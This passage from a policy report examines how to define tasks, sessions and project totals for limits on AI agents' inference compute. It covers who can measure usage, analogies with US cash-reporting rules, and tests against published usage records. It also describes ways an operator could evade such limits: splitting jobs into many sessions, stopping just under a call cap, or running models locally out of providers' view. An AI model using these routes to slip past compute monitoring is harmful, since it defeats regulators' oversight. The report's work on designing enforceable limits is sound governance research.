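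The review rule also becomes stricter as people leave agents alone for longer, which is appropriate for a limit on unsupervised work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If the work per session stayed the same, the amount done between interventions would have grown by about half. A standing assistant that nobody checks would also reach the ceiling eventually, and a brief review of its work would reset its count.

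A total per principal counts all compute, which avoids arguments about goals and restarts. It needs a time period, because otherwise every customer would eventually exceed the limit. Even a 30-day total reveals little about any one project. The average developer in the records of Zhu and colleagues would use about 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP in 30 days at the example's rate, so a company with five such developers would exceed 10^18 FLOP in an ordinary month. Multiplying the allowance by the number of developers can make the limit too loose. A company with 1,000 developers could use 10^21 FLOP, enough for two compiler projects.

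Counting per project is more precise, and software development provides some labels for identifying projects. All 16 of Carlini's agents worked in one shared code repository, and GitHub's issue numbers would link the 17 sessions in the restarted change. But a repository can hold the unrelated work of hundreds of people, and an operator can copy it and continue under a new name. Research or office work may have no such label. A total per project, with both a 24-hour and a 30-day ceiling, still seems the best default for a limit on small models with heavy inference. Unsupervised work would also have a separate count of compute since the last review.

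### The precedent in US cash reporting

US law already requires banks to add up one customer's small cash transactions over time. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the version of 13 August 2026, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and the total exceeds $10,000 in one business day. The rule covers all of the bank's domestic branches. Banks add up deposits and withdrawals separately, so deposits of $6,000 and $5,000 at two branches would require a report, but a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal would not.

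Two parts of this text would work well in a compute limit. The words "on behalf of" would connect an agent's work to its principal, whichever agent or subagent made the calls. The rule on branches could be adapted to add up a customer's use across all of a provider's products.

A rolling window fits agents better than the business day banks use to total deposits, because agents can run at any hour. A person who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday has two separate totals, and a daily compute limit would split a slow project's total in the same way. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day. Under that rule, if the daily assistant ran on Friday night, Saturday and Sunday, all three runs would count toward Monday, for a total of 5.9 × 10^15 FLOP.

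A similar rule for shops and other businesses that receive cash is closer to a project total. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business adds up cash payments over 12 months if they belong to one transaction or to related ones, and it must report within 15 days of the payment that takes the total above $10,000. A drafter would need to define "related" for agents' work, but could start with a shared goal, repository or issue.

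The comparison with cash is also weaker for a ceiling than for a reporting duty. A bank can accept a deposit and still report it, so an unnecessary report barely affects the customer, but a compute ceiling would interrupt the work. Two providers could also report different FLOP totals for the same job, depending on how they count cached tokens and attention, whereas a dollar is worth the same at every bank.

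The biggest difference is that splitting is weaker evidence of evasion for compute than for cash. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids structuring transactions to evade the report. Someone who makes a series of deposits just under $10,000 may find it hard to give an innocent reason. An operator whose harness splits a project into 2,000 sessions can easily give one, because the software keeps long work going this way. A similar ban for compute would therefore catch few people unless the limit already added sessions together, regardless of why they were split.

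## Who can keep the count

No single company sees an agent's work as completely as a bank sees a customer's cash deposits, which it can total from its own books. In the leap-year job, the model provider receives nine calls from one account. The harness operator can see that all nine came from one message, while the cloud company that owns the chips sees only how long the chips ran. The developer knows what the work was for but may never look at the token counts.

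### What each party can see

| Unit | Best placed to measure it | What that party can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model provider | Calls to other companies' models |
| Context episode | Model provider or harness operator | For the provider, the goal |
| Agent episode and its call tree | Harness operator | Models inside other companies' tools |
| Session | Harness operator | Work continued in another product |
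| Task | User, with the harness operator's log | Computing outside that harness |
| One principal's total | Model provider, by account | Other accounts and other providers |
| Chip-hours | Cloud company | Which tasks the chips were working on |

Providers' records are best for single calls. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all report token counts for each call and list cached and reasoning tokens separately. None reports the energy a call used, so a limit in joules would need new measurements.

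Grouping the calls is much harder. Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to link separate requests from customers' own software into agent sessions, so for its study of autonomy it analysed about a million of those customers' tool calls one at a time. But it could follow work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own harness, and has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

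A provider could recover some of the links between calls. Calls that continue the same history begin with the same text, which the cache already checks for. Anthropic also cryptographically signs its models' reasoning, so the server can confirm that Claude wrote it when a harness sends it back in a later call. According to Ansari, the signatures work across Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's services. If each signature also identified the call it came from, a provider could chain calls together, but the chain would probably have the same gaps as a context episode.

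The harness operator is therefore the natural party to count agent episodes and call trees. But the operator is often the customer. A company that writes its own harness may hold the only log of its tasks, and the limit would restrict that same company.

The provider's account totals can be used to check that log. If the harness operator reports 40 million fresh tokens across its tasks in a month and the provider counted 60 million for the same account, a third of the tokens are missing from the log. The check wouldn't reveal an operator who reported every token but split one large task into twenty small ones.

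### Work split between companies

Suppose the agent fixing ten programs splits its calls between two providers. The first serves the lead agent and five subagents and counts 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The second serves the other five subagents and counts 9.8 × 10^15. The whole job uses 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP, but neither provider would see a violation of a 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP ceiling. The harness operator could add the two counts together. The providers could do so only if they exchanged records and could tell that both accounts belonged to the same customer.

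*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the same weakness in training thresholds. A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies, and this would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information. Inference is even easier to divide, and the companies may answer to different regulators. Ansari notes that a request can come from one country and go to a provider based in a second, which runs it in a data centre in a third.

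Now suppose the ten subagents run gpt-oss-120b on the developer's own machine, and only the lead agent uses a commercial model. The provider sees nine of the 99 calls. Those nine use about two thirds of the FLOP because the local model is much smaller, but nearly all the searching and editing happens out of the provider's view. If the lead agent also ran locally, no provider would see any of the calls. Ansari writes that models on private machines have no shared monitoring, and suggests regulating the chips instead.

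Some networks divide a single request among computers in different places, so there may be no single party that can measure even one model call.

### How ready the monitoring tools are

Ansari's study is the most detailed attempt so far to identify existing controls on inference. It lists 20 mechanisms: six for monitoring, which produce evidence of what a system is doing; seven for verification, which help show that the evidence is true; and seven for enforcement, such as limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Fifteen are based on technology in commercial use, including all seven enforcement mechanisms but only four of the six for monitoring.

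A mechanism gets the top readiness rating if a major provider has its technical basis in production. Ansari states that this doesn't mean a regulator could rely on the result. The mechanism is ready only if the deployer (the company running the model) cooperates and the user has low or moderate resources.

To test this, Ansari considered 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, three against a state-level user, and none against a state-level deployer, which can run models on its own machines and ignore a commercial provider's counters. Token counting, the mechanism most important to a compute limit, is adequate against three of the 12 kinds of adversary and doesn't apply to six.

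These ratings are one person's judgement of product documentation saved in May 2026. A second rater independently scored seven mechanisms chosen at random, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Agreement was 0.74 on the usual measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It falls to 0.53 if small disagreements count as much as large ones. With only seven mechanisms, one changed rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. Nobody rescored the ratings of how the mechanisms hold up against adversaries.

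Ansari also searched the documentation by keyword instead of reading it in full, and the AWS guide alone has about 4,800 pages. The ratings can therefore show that a company describes a feature, but not how well it works.

A per-task limit has a more basic problem, because none of the six monitoring mechanisms groups calls into tasks. The figure of 15 out of 20 is encouraging for a limit on each call or account, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could enforce a limit on each task.

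### The privacy cost of linking calls

A provider can add up an account's computing from just the token counts, the model's size and the customer's name, most of which it needs for billing anyway. Deciding whether two calls serve the same goal can also require the text of the calls. Suppose one call asks why a date function fails on 29 February and another, an hour later, asks for a test of the billing program. The token counts don't show whether the second continues the first, so unless the harness labels the calls, a person or a program has to read both.

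Ansari compares monitoring at this level to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and says it is unresolved whether privacy law would allow it. The provider may also no longer have the text when a regulator asks for it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. For those customers, the provider could link calls only as they arrived.

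Software could read the conversations so that no employee sees them. Anthropic's usage studies work roughly this way. Claude sorts the records, and staff see grouped results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that outside researchers in a pilot programme also received only aggregated outputs, after legal and privacy review. Aggregation protects people well in a statistical study, but a compute limit has to produce a result about an individual customer.

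The software also makes mistakes. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that some recorded a person's involvement where there was none. Under a limit on unsupervised work, each such error could reset the count.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to check confidential records without handing them over. The company being checked gives the inspector signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone changed the records. Later, the inspector picks some records at random, and the company enters them into a secure system that both sides trust to release only an agreed kind of answer. For a task log, the answer could be whether calls listed under separate tasks had separate goals. Software would still have to read the sampled conversations, but most conversations would stay unread, and the inspector would receive only the answer.

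### Counting by customer

The alternative is to count inference compute without identifying tasks. Caputo (2025) suggests in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that cloud companies track large amounts of inference and report them to a regulator, unless the regulator has authorised the work or trusts the customer. The threshold would be some amount above the compute used to train the model.

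That threshold is very high. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a customer would have to process about 50 trillion fresh tokens to match the training compute. The compiler project used roughly 1/23,000 of that amount. Caputo acknowledges that the approach might not work, because a model might become dangerous without an extraordinary amount of inference. He also acknowledges that it is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the regulator has to learn what the computing was for.

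Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists the type and number of chips a customer reserves, how long the customer uses them, the network traffic and the customer's billing details. Cloud companies don't collect the customer's code or data. But chip-hours give only an upper limit on FLOP, because a chip might spend much of an hour waiting for memory or for work. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second could do at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, enough for about 1,800 leap-year jobs.

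Seferis and Fist designed their method to catch training runs that a developer has split up to avoid a threshold. The method adds up a customer's successive workloads, and includes parallel ones if they exchange a lot of data. Seferis and Fist concede that it would fail if the parts could train almost independently. Parallel attempts at inference already have this independence, because they don't need to exchange data until someone compares the answers. A customer's inference total should therefore include all of their workloads, whether or not they appear connected.

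First, the cloud company has to separate inference from training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports 98.2% accuracy at recognising training across all its test data, using chip measurements that reveal nothing about the model or its data.

When an AI company rents chips to serve the public, the cloud company sees one large customer. If the regulator exempts the AI company as a trusted party, it also exempts everyone who uses that company's models. Cloud companies therefore have to count customers who run their own models, and model providers have to count accounts that buy calls.

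Providers already cap the number of tokens an account can use per minute. Ansari lists Anthropic's limits as 30,000 input tokens a minute for the lowest paid tier and up to 10 million for a higher one. At the higher rate, an account could send the compiler project's 2 billion input tokens in under four hours. These caps show that a provider can enforce a limit on each account, though providers set the current caps for other purposes.

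Like any total per principal, a customer total is hard to reset but shows little about any one project. A customer can start a new total by opening a second account, but not by restarting a task. A task limit could pause the compiler project without affecting a company's other developers, whereas an account cap would stop everyone who shares the account.

### Logging all of a company's computing

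*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a count for a whole AI company. The company would log all its computing in chip-hours, converted to a common type of chip, and label each entry as research and development, inference for customers, inference for its own staff, or monitoring. It would then estimate how much went into making AI more capable, publish the shares every two weeks or so, and have an outside auditor check them.

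*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* aims to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean (2026) discuss it in a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing to about 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

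A company could have its agents run a million small experiments, each well below any per-task limit, and together they might speed up work on its next model considerably. This log would include them all, however the company divided them into tasks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the amount of computing and its division between training and inference can be verified now or in the near future. Separating research that improves capabilities from other research is harder, and Dean and Larsen say they have no crisp definition.

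A company-wide log would be almost useless for spotting a single large task. At a tenth of the peak speed assumed above, the compiler project would take about 1,200 chip-hours. A company with 100,000 such chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the total, the error would be as large as 1,700 compiler projects.

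The two rules could work against each other. A company that moved its chips from research to customers would do well under Dean and Larsen's proposal, but those customers could use the extra computing for the long tasks that a per-task limit is meant to restrain.

The database behind the published shares would contain more detail. It would record which agent started each research job and which agents and workloads that job started, so an auditor could reconstruct the call trees of the company's own research agents. For customers, it would record the account, the model, the tokens and, unless the customer had opted out of storage, the conversation. An auditor could total each customer's use from those entries but would have to read the conversations to find the tasks.

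## Writing the definition and testing it on usage records

Once a drafter has decided what to count and who should count it, the definition can be short. The example below is not quoted from any law or bill, and would suit a limit on small models with heavy inference.

1. A task starts with the first model call after a user's message, a scheduled start or a request from another program.
2. The task ends when its agent finishes, fails or receives an order to stop, and every agent it started has also stopped. A question, an approval, a correction or a request to try again does not end the task.
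3. The count includes every call that the task's agents make to any AI model, whether or not anyone uses the result, and any model training they start. It leaves out safety checks that return only a verdict.
4. Each token counts once, when it first enters an agent's history or when a model writes it. The model's provider declares the FLOP per token.
5. One principal's tasks on the same project add up over any 24 hours and over any 30 days. Affiliated companies are one principal.
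6. The harness operator keeps the running total and reports it as soon as it passes the limit. The model provider reports the account's total tokens, so that a regulator can compare the two.

A separate line would set the limits, such as 10^18 FLOP in 24 hours and 5 × 10^18 in 30 days.

Adding up compute by project makes the boundaries between tasks less important. An operator who splits one job into twenty tasks gets the same total, and the compute used to write a plan still counts when another agent carries it out later. Disputes would probably shift to what counts as a project, so a regulator would have to publish examples for work that has no shared repository or issue number.

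A limit on unsupervised work needs different wording, for example:

> An unsupervised run starts with the first model call after a person reviews a project's work. It ends when a person next reviews the work and records what they checked. The run includes every tool action and model call by the project's agents, across all sessions and schedules, and each token counts once. The harness operator reports the run when it passes 1,000 actions or 10^18 FLOP.

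This version has no fixed time window, because a run could last for months if nobody looked at it. It also relies entirely on the harness operator, since a model provider can't see every action an agent takes.

### The example job under different definitions

Suppose the leap-year job grows into a daily routine. A lead agent and ten subagents each make five attempts at a nine-call job every day for twenty days. With these illustrative numbers, the routine has 9 × 5 × 11 × 20 = 9,900 calls, each the same size as before. The table applies the factors one at a time and leaves out attention compute.

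| What one unit includes | Model calls | FLOP, fresh tokens only | FLOP, cached tokens in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^16 |
| One attempt by one agent (× 9) | 9 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^17 |
| Five attempts (× 5) | 45 | 9.8 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Eleven agents (× 11) | 495 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Twenty days (× 20) | 9,900 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

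The largest figure is about a million times the smallest. The agents do the same work in every row, and the rows differ only in how much of that work counts as one unit.

The caching rule accounts for a factor of 110, more than any other choice in the table. If that factor were about 22, as it is for the coding records as a whole, the range would still be more than 200,000.

Under the sample definition, the routine uses 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP a day, about a ninth of the daily limit, if all the fresh tokens are new text. The twenty days together use 43% of the 30-day limit, so the agents comply with both limits. If the definition counted cached tokens in full, the agents would exceed the daily limit on the 42nd of the first day's 495 calls.

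The wording for unsupervised work gives a different result. Each nine-call attempt contains eight tool requests, so the agents take 440 actions a day. If nobody reviews the work, the operator has to report it on the third day. A review every evening would keep each run at 440 actions, and the operator would never have to report it.

### How to test a definition

GitHub had to replace the "premium request" as Copilot's billing unit because the way people used the product had changed. A quick question could cost the user the same as an agent session lasting several hours, and GitHub (2026) called this pricing "no longer sustainable". Since 1 June 2026, most customers have paid by the token, with input, output and cached tokens each charged at the model's published rates.

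A legislature can't replace a unit as easily as a company can, so a drafter should test the definition on records of real use before anyone adopts it:

1. Choose a record that lists each model call with its time, its token counts and any labels for the user, session or project.
2. Group the calls into units as the definition requires, and report how many calls don't fit into any unit.
3. Apply the limit. Report the share of units over it and the share of all compute that those units used.
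4. Change one clause, repeat the test and list the cases that move from one side of the limit to the other.

The share of units shows how many people would have to deal with the rule, and the share of compute shows how much of the activity the rule would cover. A limit is efficient if it catches few units but most of the compute, and it mainly creates paperwork if it catches many units but little compute.

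Many calls may not fit any unit. In the Microsoft records of Arya and colleagues, about 28% of Enterprise Chat's 104 million calls had no valid session identifier, so a limit per session would have missed them. In *SMetric*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied two clusters of machines that serve a commercial coding agent and had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards because the calls carried no session identifier. A provider without these identifiers could help with a later audit but couldn't reliably stop a session at a limit, which is another reason to have the harness operator keep the running total.

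The record also has to cover enough time and include all the relevant tokens. Wang and colleagues' data cover two busy hours on one day in May 2026, which is too short to test a 24-hour window. Liu and colleagues' GitHub Copilot records leave out reasoning tokens, so a FLOP total based on those records would be too low.

The public data set from Zhu and colleagues is better suited to an outside test. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on how agent services split text into tokens, processed the released data independently and got the same totals for sessions, calls and tokens. The data set replaces the names of users, projects and sessions with stable pseudonyms, so a tester could add up each project's compute over 24 hours or 30 days. But it omits the text of the messages, so a tester couldn't check whether two projects listed separately were really the same project.

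### What a limit of 100 calls would catch

Published percentiles are enough for a rough test of a limit, such as 100 model calls. In the records of Zhu and colleagues, the 99th percentile for a user task is 86 calls after the first, so under 1% of tasks would exceed the limit. The 90th percentile for a session is 135 calls that follow a tool result, so over 10% of sessions would exceed it.

These percentages are shares of different totals. The records contain about 39,000 tasks and 4,265 sessions, so the limit would catch fewer than about 390 tasks if applied per task, or more than 426 sessions if applied per session. A regulator would receive more reports under the session rule, but not necessarily ten times as many.

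Other records give different results for the same limit:

| Record | User tasks over 100 calls | Sessions over 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: Claude Code and Codex | Under 1% | Over 10% |
| Liu and colleagues: GitHub Copilot | Under 10% | About 10% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Ant Group's platform | Under 1% | Between 1% and 5% |
| Arya and colleagues: Deep Research | Only a mean (9.4 calls) | At least 1% |
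| Arya and colleagues: Enterprise Chat | Only a mean (2.5 calls) | Under 1% |

A 100-call session is fairly common for a coding agent but rare for an office chatbot. A drafter who tested the limit only on chat records could conclude that it would affect almost nobody, and then find that it affected one in ten coding sessions.

Cost shows the same effect of the unit. Zhu and colleagues applied the providers' list prices to their records:

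| Unit | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | $0.07 | $0.11 | $0.20 | $0.72 |
| User task | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

A $10 limit would catch under 1% of tasks and over 10% of sessions, much like the 100-call limit. The mean cost is about 1.6 times the median for calls and about 16 times the median for sessions. Larger units are more unequal in size, so a single threshold separates heavy use from ordinary use more sharply for sessions than for calls. Cost is only a rough guide to compute, because 59.5% of the spending was on reading cached tokens, which takes little new arithmetic.

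The best figures on how much activity a limit would catch come from Ant Group's platform, where the median session has two model calls and the 95th percentile is 76. According to Zheng and colleagues, the top 5% of sessions account for 56.1% of all calls, so a limit of about 76 calls would catch one session in twenty and more than half the activity. The top 10% account for 67.9%, so lowering the limit to catch twice as many sessions would add only about a fifth to the calls covered.

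Tokens are also highly concentrated in a small share of sessions. Zheng and colleagues picked out the sessions that ranked in the top fifth for fresh input, output, and the amount of history held over time. These made up 14.3% of sessions but had 92.3% of the fresh input tokens and 86.0% of the output tokens. If all sessions had used models of the same size, this group would account for roughly nine tenths of the compute under the 2N rule. Wang and colleagues similarly found over 80% of tokens in the top quarter of sessions.

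The coding records allow only a minimum estimate of the share of calls made by sessions over the 100-call limit. The average session has 73.6 calls that follow a tool result. Based on the percentiles, sessions within the limit can contribute at most about 45 to that average, so sessions over the limit must make at least 39% of such calls. The percentiles for tasks are too widely spaced to give any minimum, so a tester would have to use the data set itself.

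### Cases that change sides

The rule on compaction would determine whether many of the heaviest sessions exceed a call limit. In the Copilot records, 7.8% of sessions replaced their history with a summary at least once, and those sessions accounted for 37.1% of all model calls. They averaged about 193 calls each, 4.8 times the average for all sessions. If the count continued through compaction, the average session in this group would exceed a 100-call limit. These sessions compacted 1.7 times on average, so restarting the count each time would divide them into parts averaging about 72 calls, which is within the limit.

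The caching clause can affect whether a task that follows a break exceeds the limit. *TokTier* calculates from Zhu and colleagues' data that the cached share of a call's input averages 96% after a gap of less than a minute and 17% after more than an hour. If the definition counted tokens again each time the model reprocessed them, the first call after a long break could push a job like the leap-year fix over a limit of 10^16 FLOP. The sample definition avoids this by counting each token once.

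A session limit set at the top 5% of sessions on Ant Group's platform would lose at most a fifth of the calls it caught if it ignored automated tasks, even though automated triggers start 35.8% of the tasks there. Sessions with only user-triggered tasks make 80.1% of the calls in that top 5%. A clause covering automated triggers is still worth having, since an operator could otherwise avoid the limit by scheduling large jobs.

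Changing the unit of a limit from the task to the person can change which users it catches. Liu and colleagues sort Copilot users into five types. "Deep-loop" users, 9.2% of users, give the agent long jobs and have a median of six turns in the week, at 1.1 million tokens per turn. "Coders", 30.4% of users, have a median of 50 turns at 417,000 tokens each. Multiplying these medians gives about 6.6 million tokens a week for a deep-loop user and 21 million for a coder. A limit of one million tokens per turn would catch the typical deep-loop user but not the typical coder, while a limit of ten million tokens per person per week would do the opposite.

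Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, and most of these tokens were cached. Even so, the example shows why a drafter should check which cases a limit catches as well as how many, since two definitions could catch the same share of users with almost no overlap between the two groups.

### What usage records cannot show

A record of calls and tokens doesn't show whether the work was dangerous. Many large tasks may just be going badly. Liu and colleagues found that 9.1% of Copilot turns were long loops of failures and retries, with a median of 36 model calls. Fewer than 10% of all turns had more than 16 calls, so at least 45% of the turns that exceeded a 30-call limit would involve agents struggling with problems such as failed builds or missing software.

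Risky work can also use little compute. When Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls for risk, retrieving patients' medical records was one of the higher-scoring groups, at 4.4 out of 10. An agent could probably do that in two or three model calls, far below any limit discussed here. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and a count of calls or actions gives those the same weight as opening a file.

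Reading the content helps but doesn't settle the question. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered had taken place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were tests. A regulator could have reviewers read a random sample of tasks from each side of a proposed limit, with privacy safeguards. If harmful work were no more common above the limit than below it, the limit would do little more than separate tasks by size.

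Records made without a limit also can't show how people would behave under one. An operator who knows about a 100-call limit can have the agent stop at 99, or combine several tool requests in one call. A new cluster of tasks just under the limit would be one sign of this, so a regulator should keep the earlier records for comparison.

Existing usage records may already reflect the effects of billing rules. The Copilot data cover the first week of June 2026, which began on the day GitHub started charging most customers by the token. Some users may have responded by cutting back or choosing cheaper models. The data include no earlier week for comparison, so nobody can separate those responses from ordinary use. Customers on annual plans could also keep the old billing unit until their plans ran out, so the data may combine people with different reasons to save tokens.

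Records also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens as in November 2025, according to Johnston and colleagues. A monthly limit set at ten times the median researcher's output in November would have been less than a fifth of the median by June. OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, but individual Codex users are changing their habits too. The share who ask for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

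The definition can probably last longer than the numerical limit. A statute could fix the definition's clauses and let the regulator adjust the limit, as the European Commission can adjust the training threshold. The regulator would first repeat the test on new records, at least once a year. Those records should also come from more kinds of work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, but some of the most detailed records cover only software engineering, so a limit based on them could be badly wrong for agents in finance, medicine or customer service.
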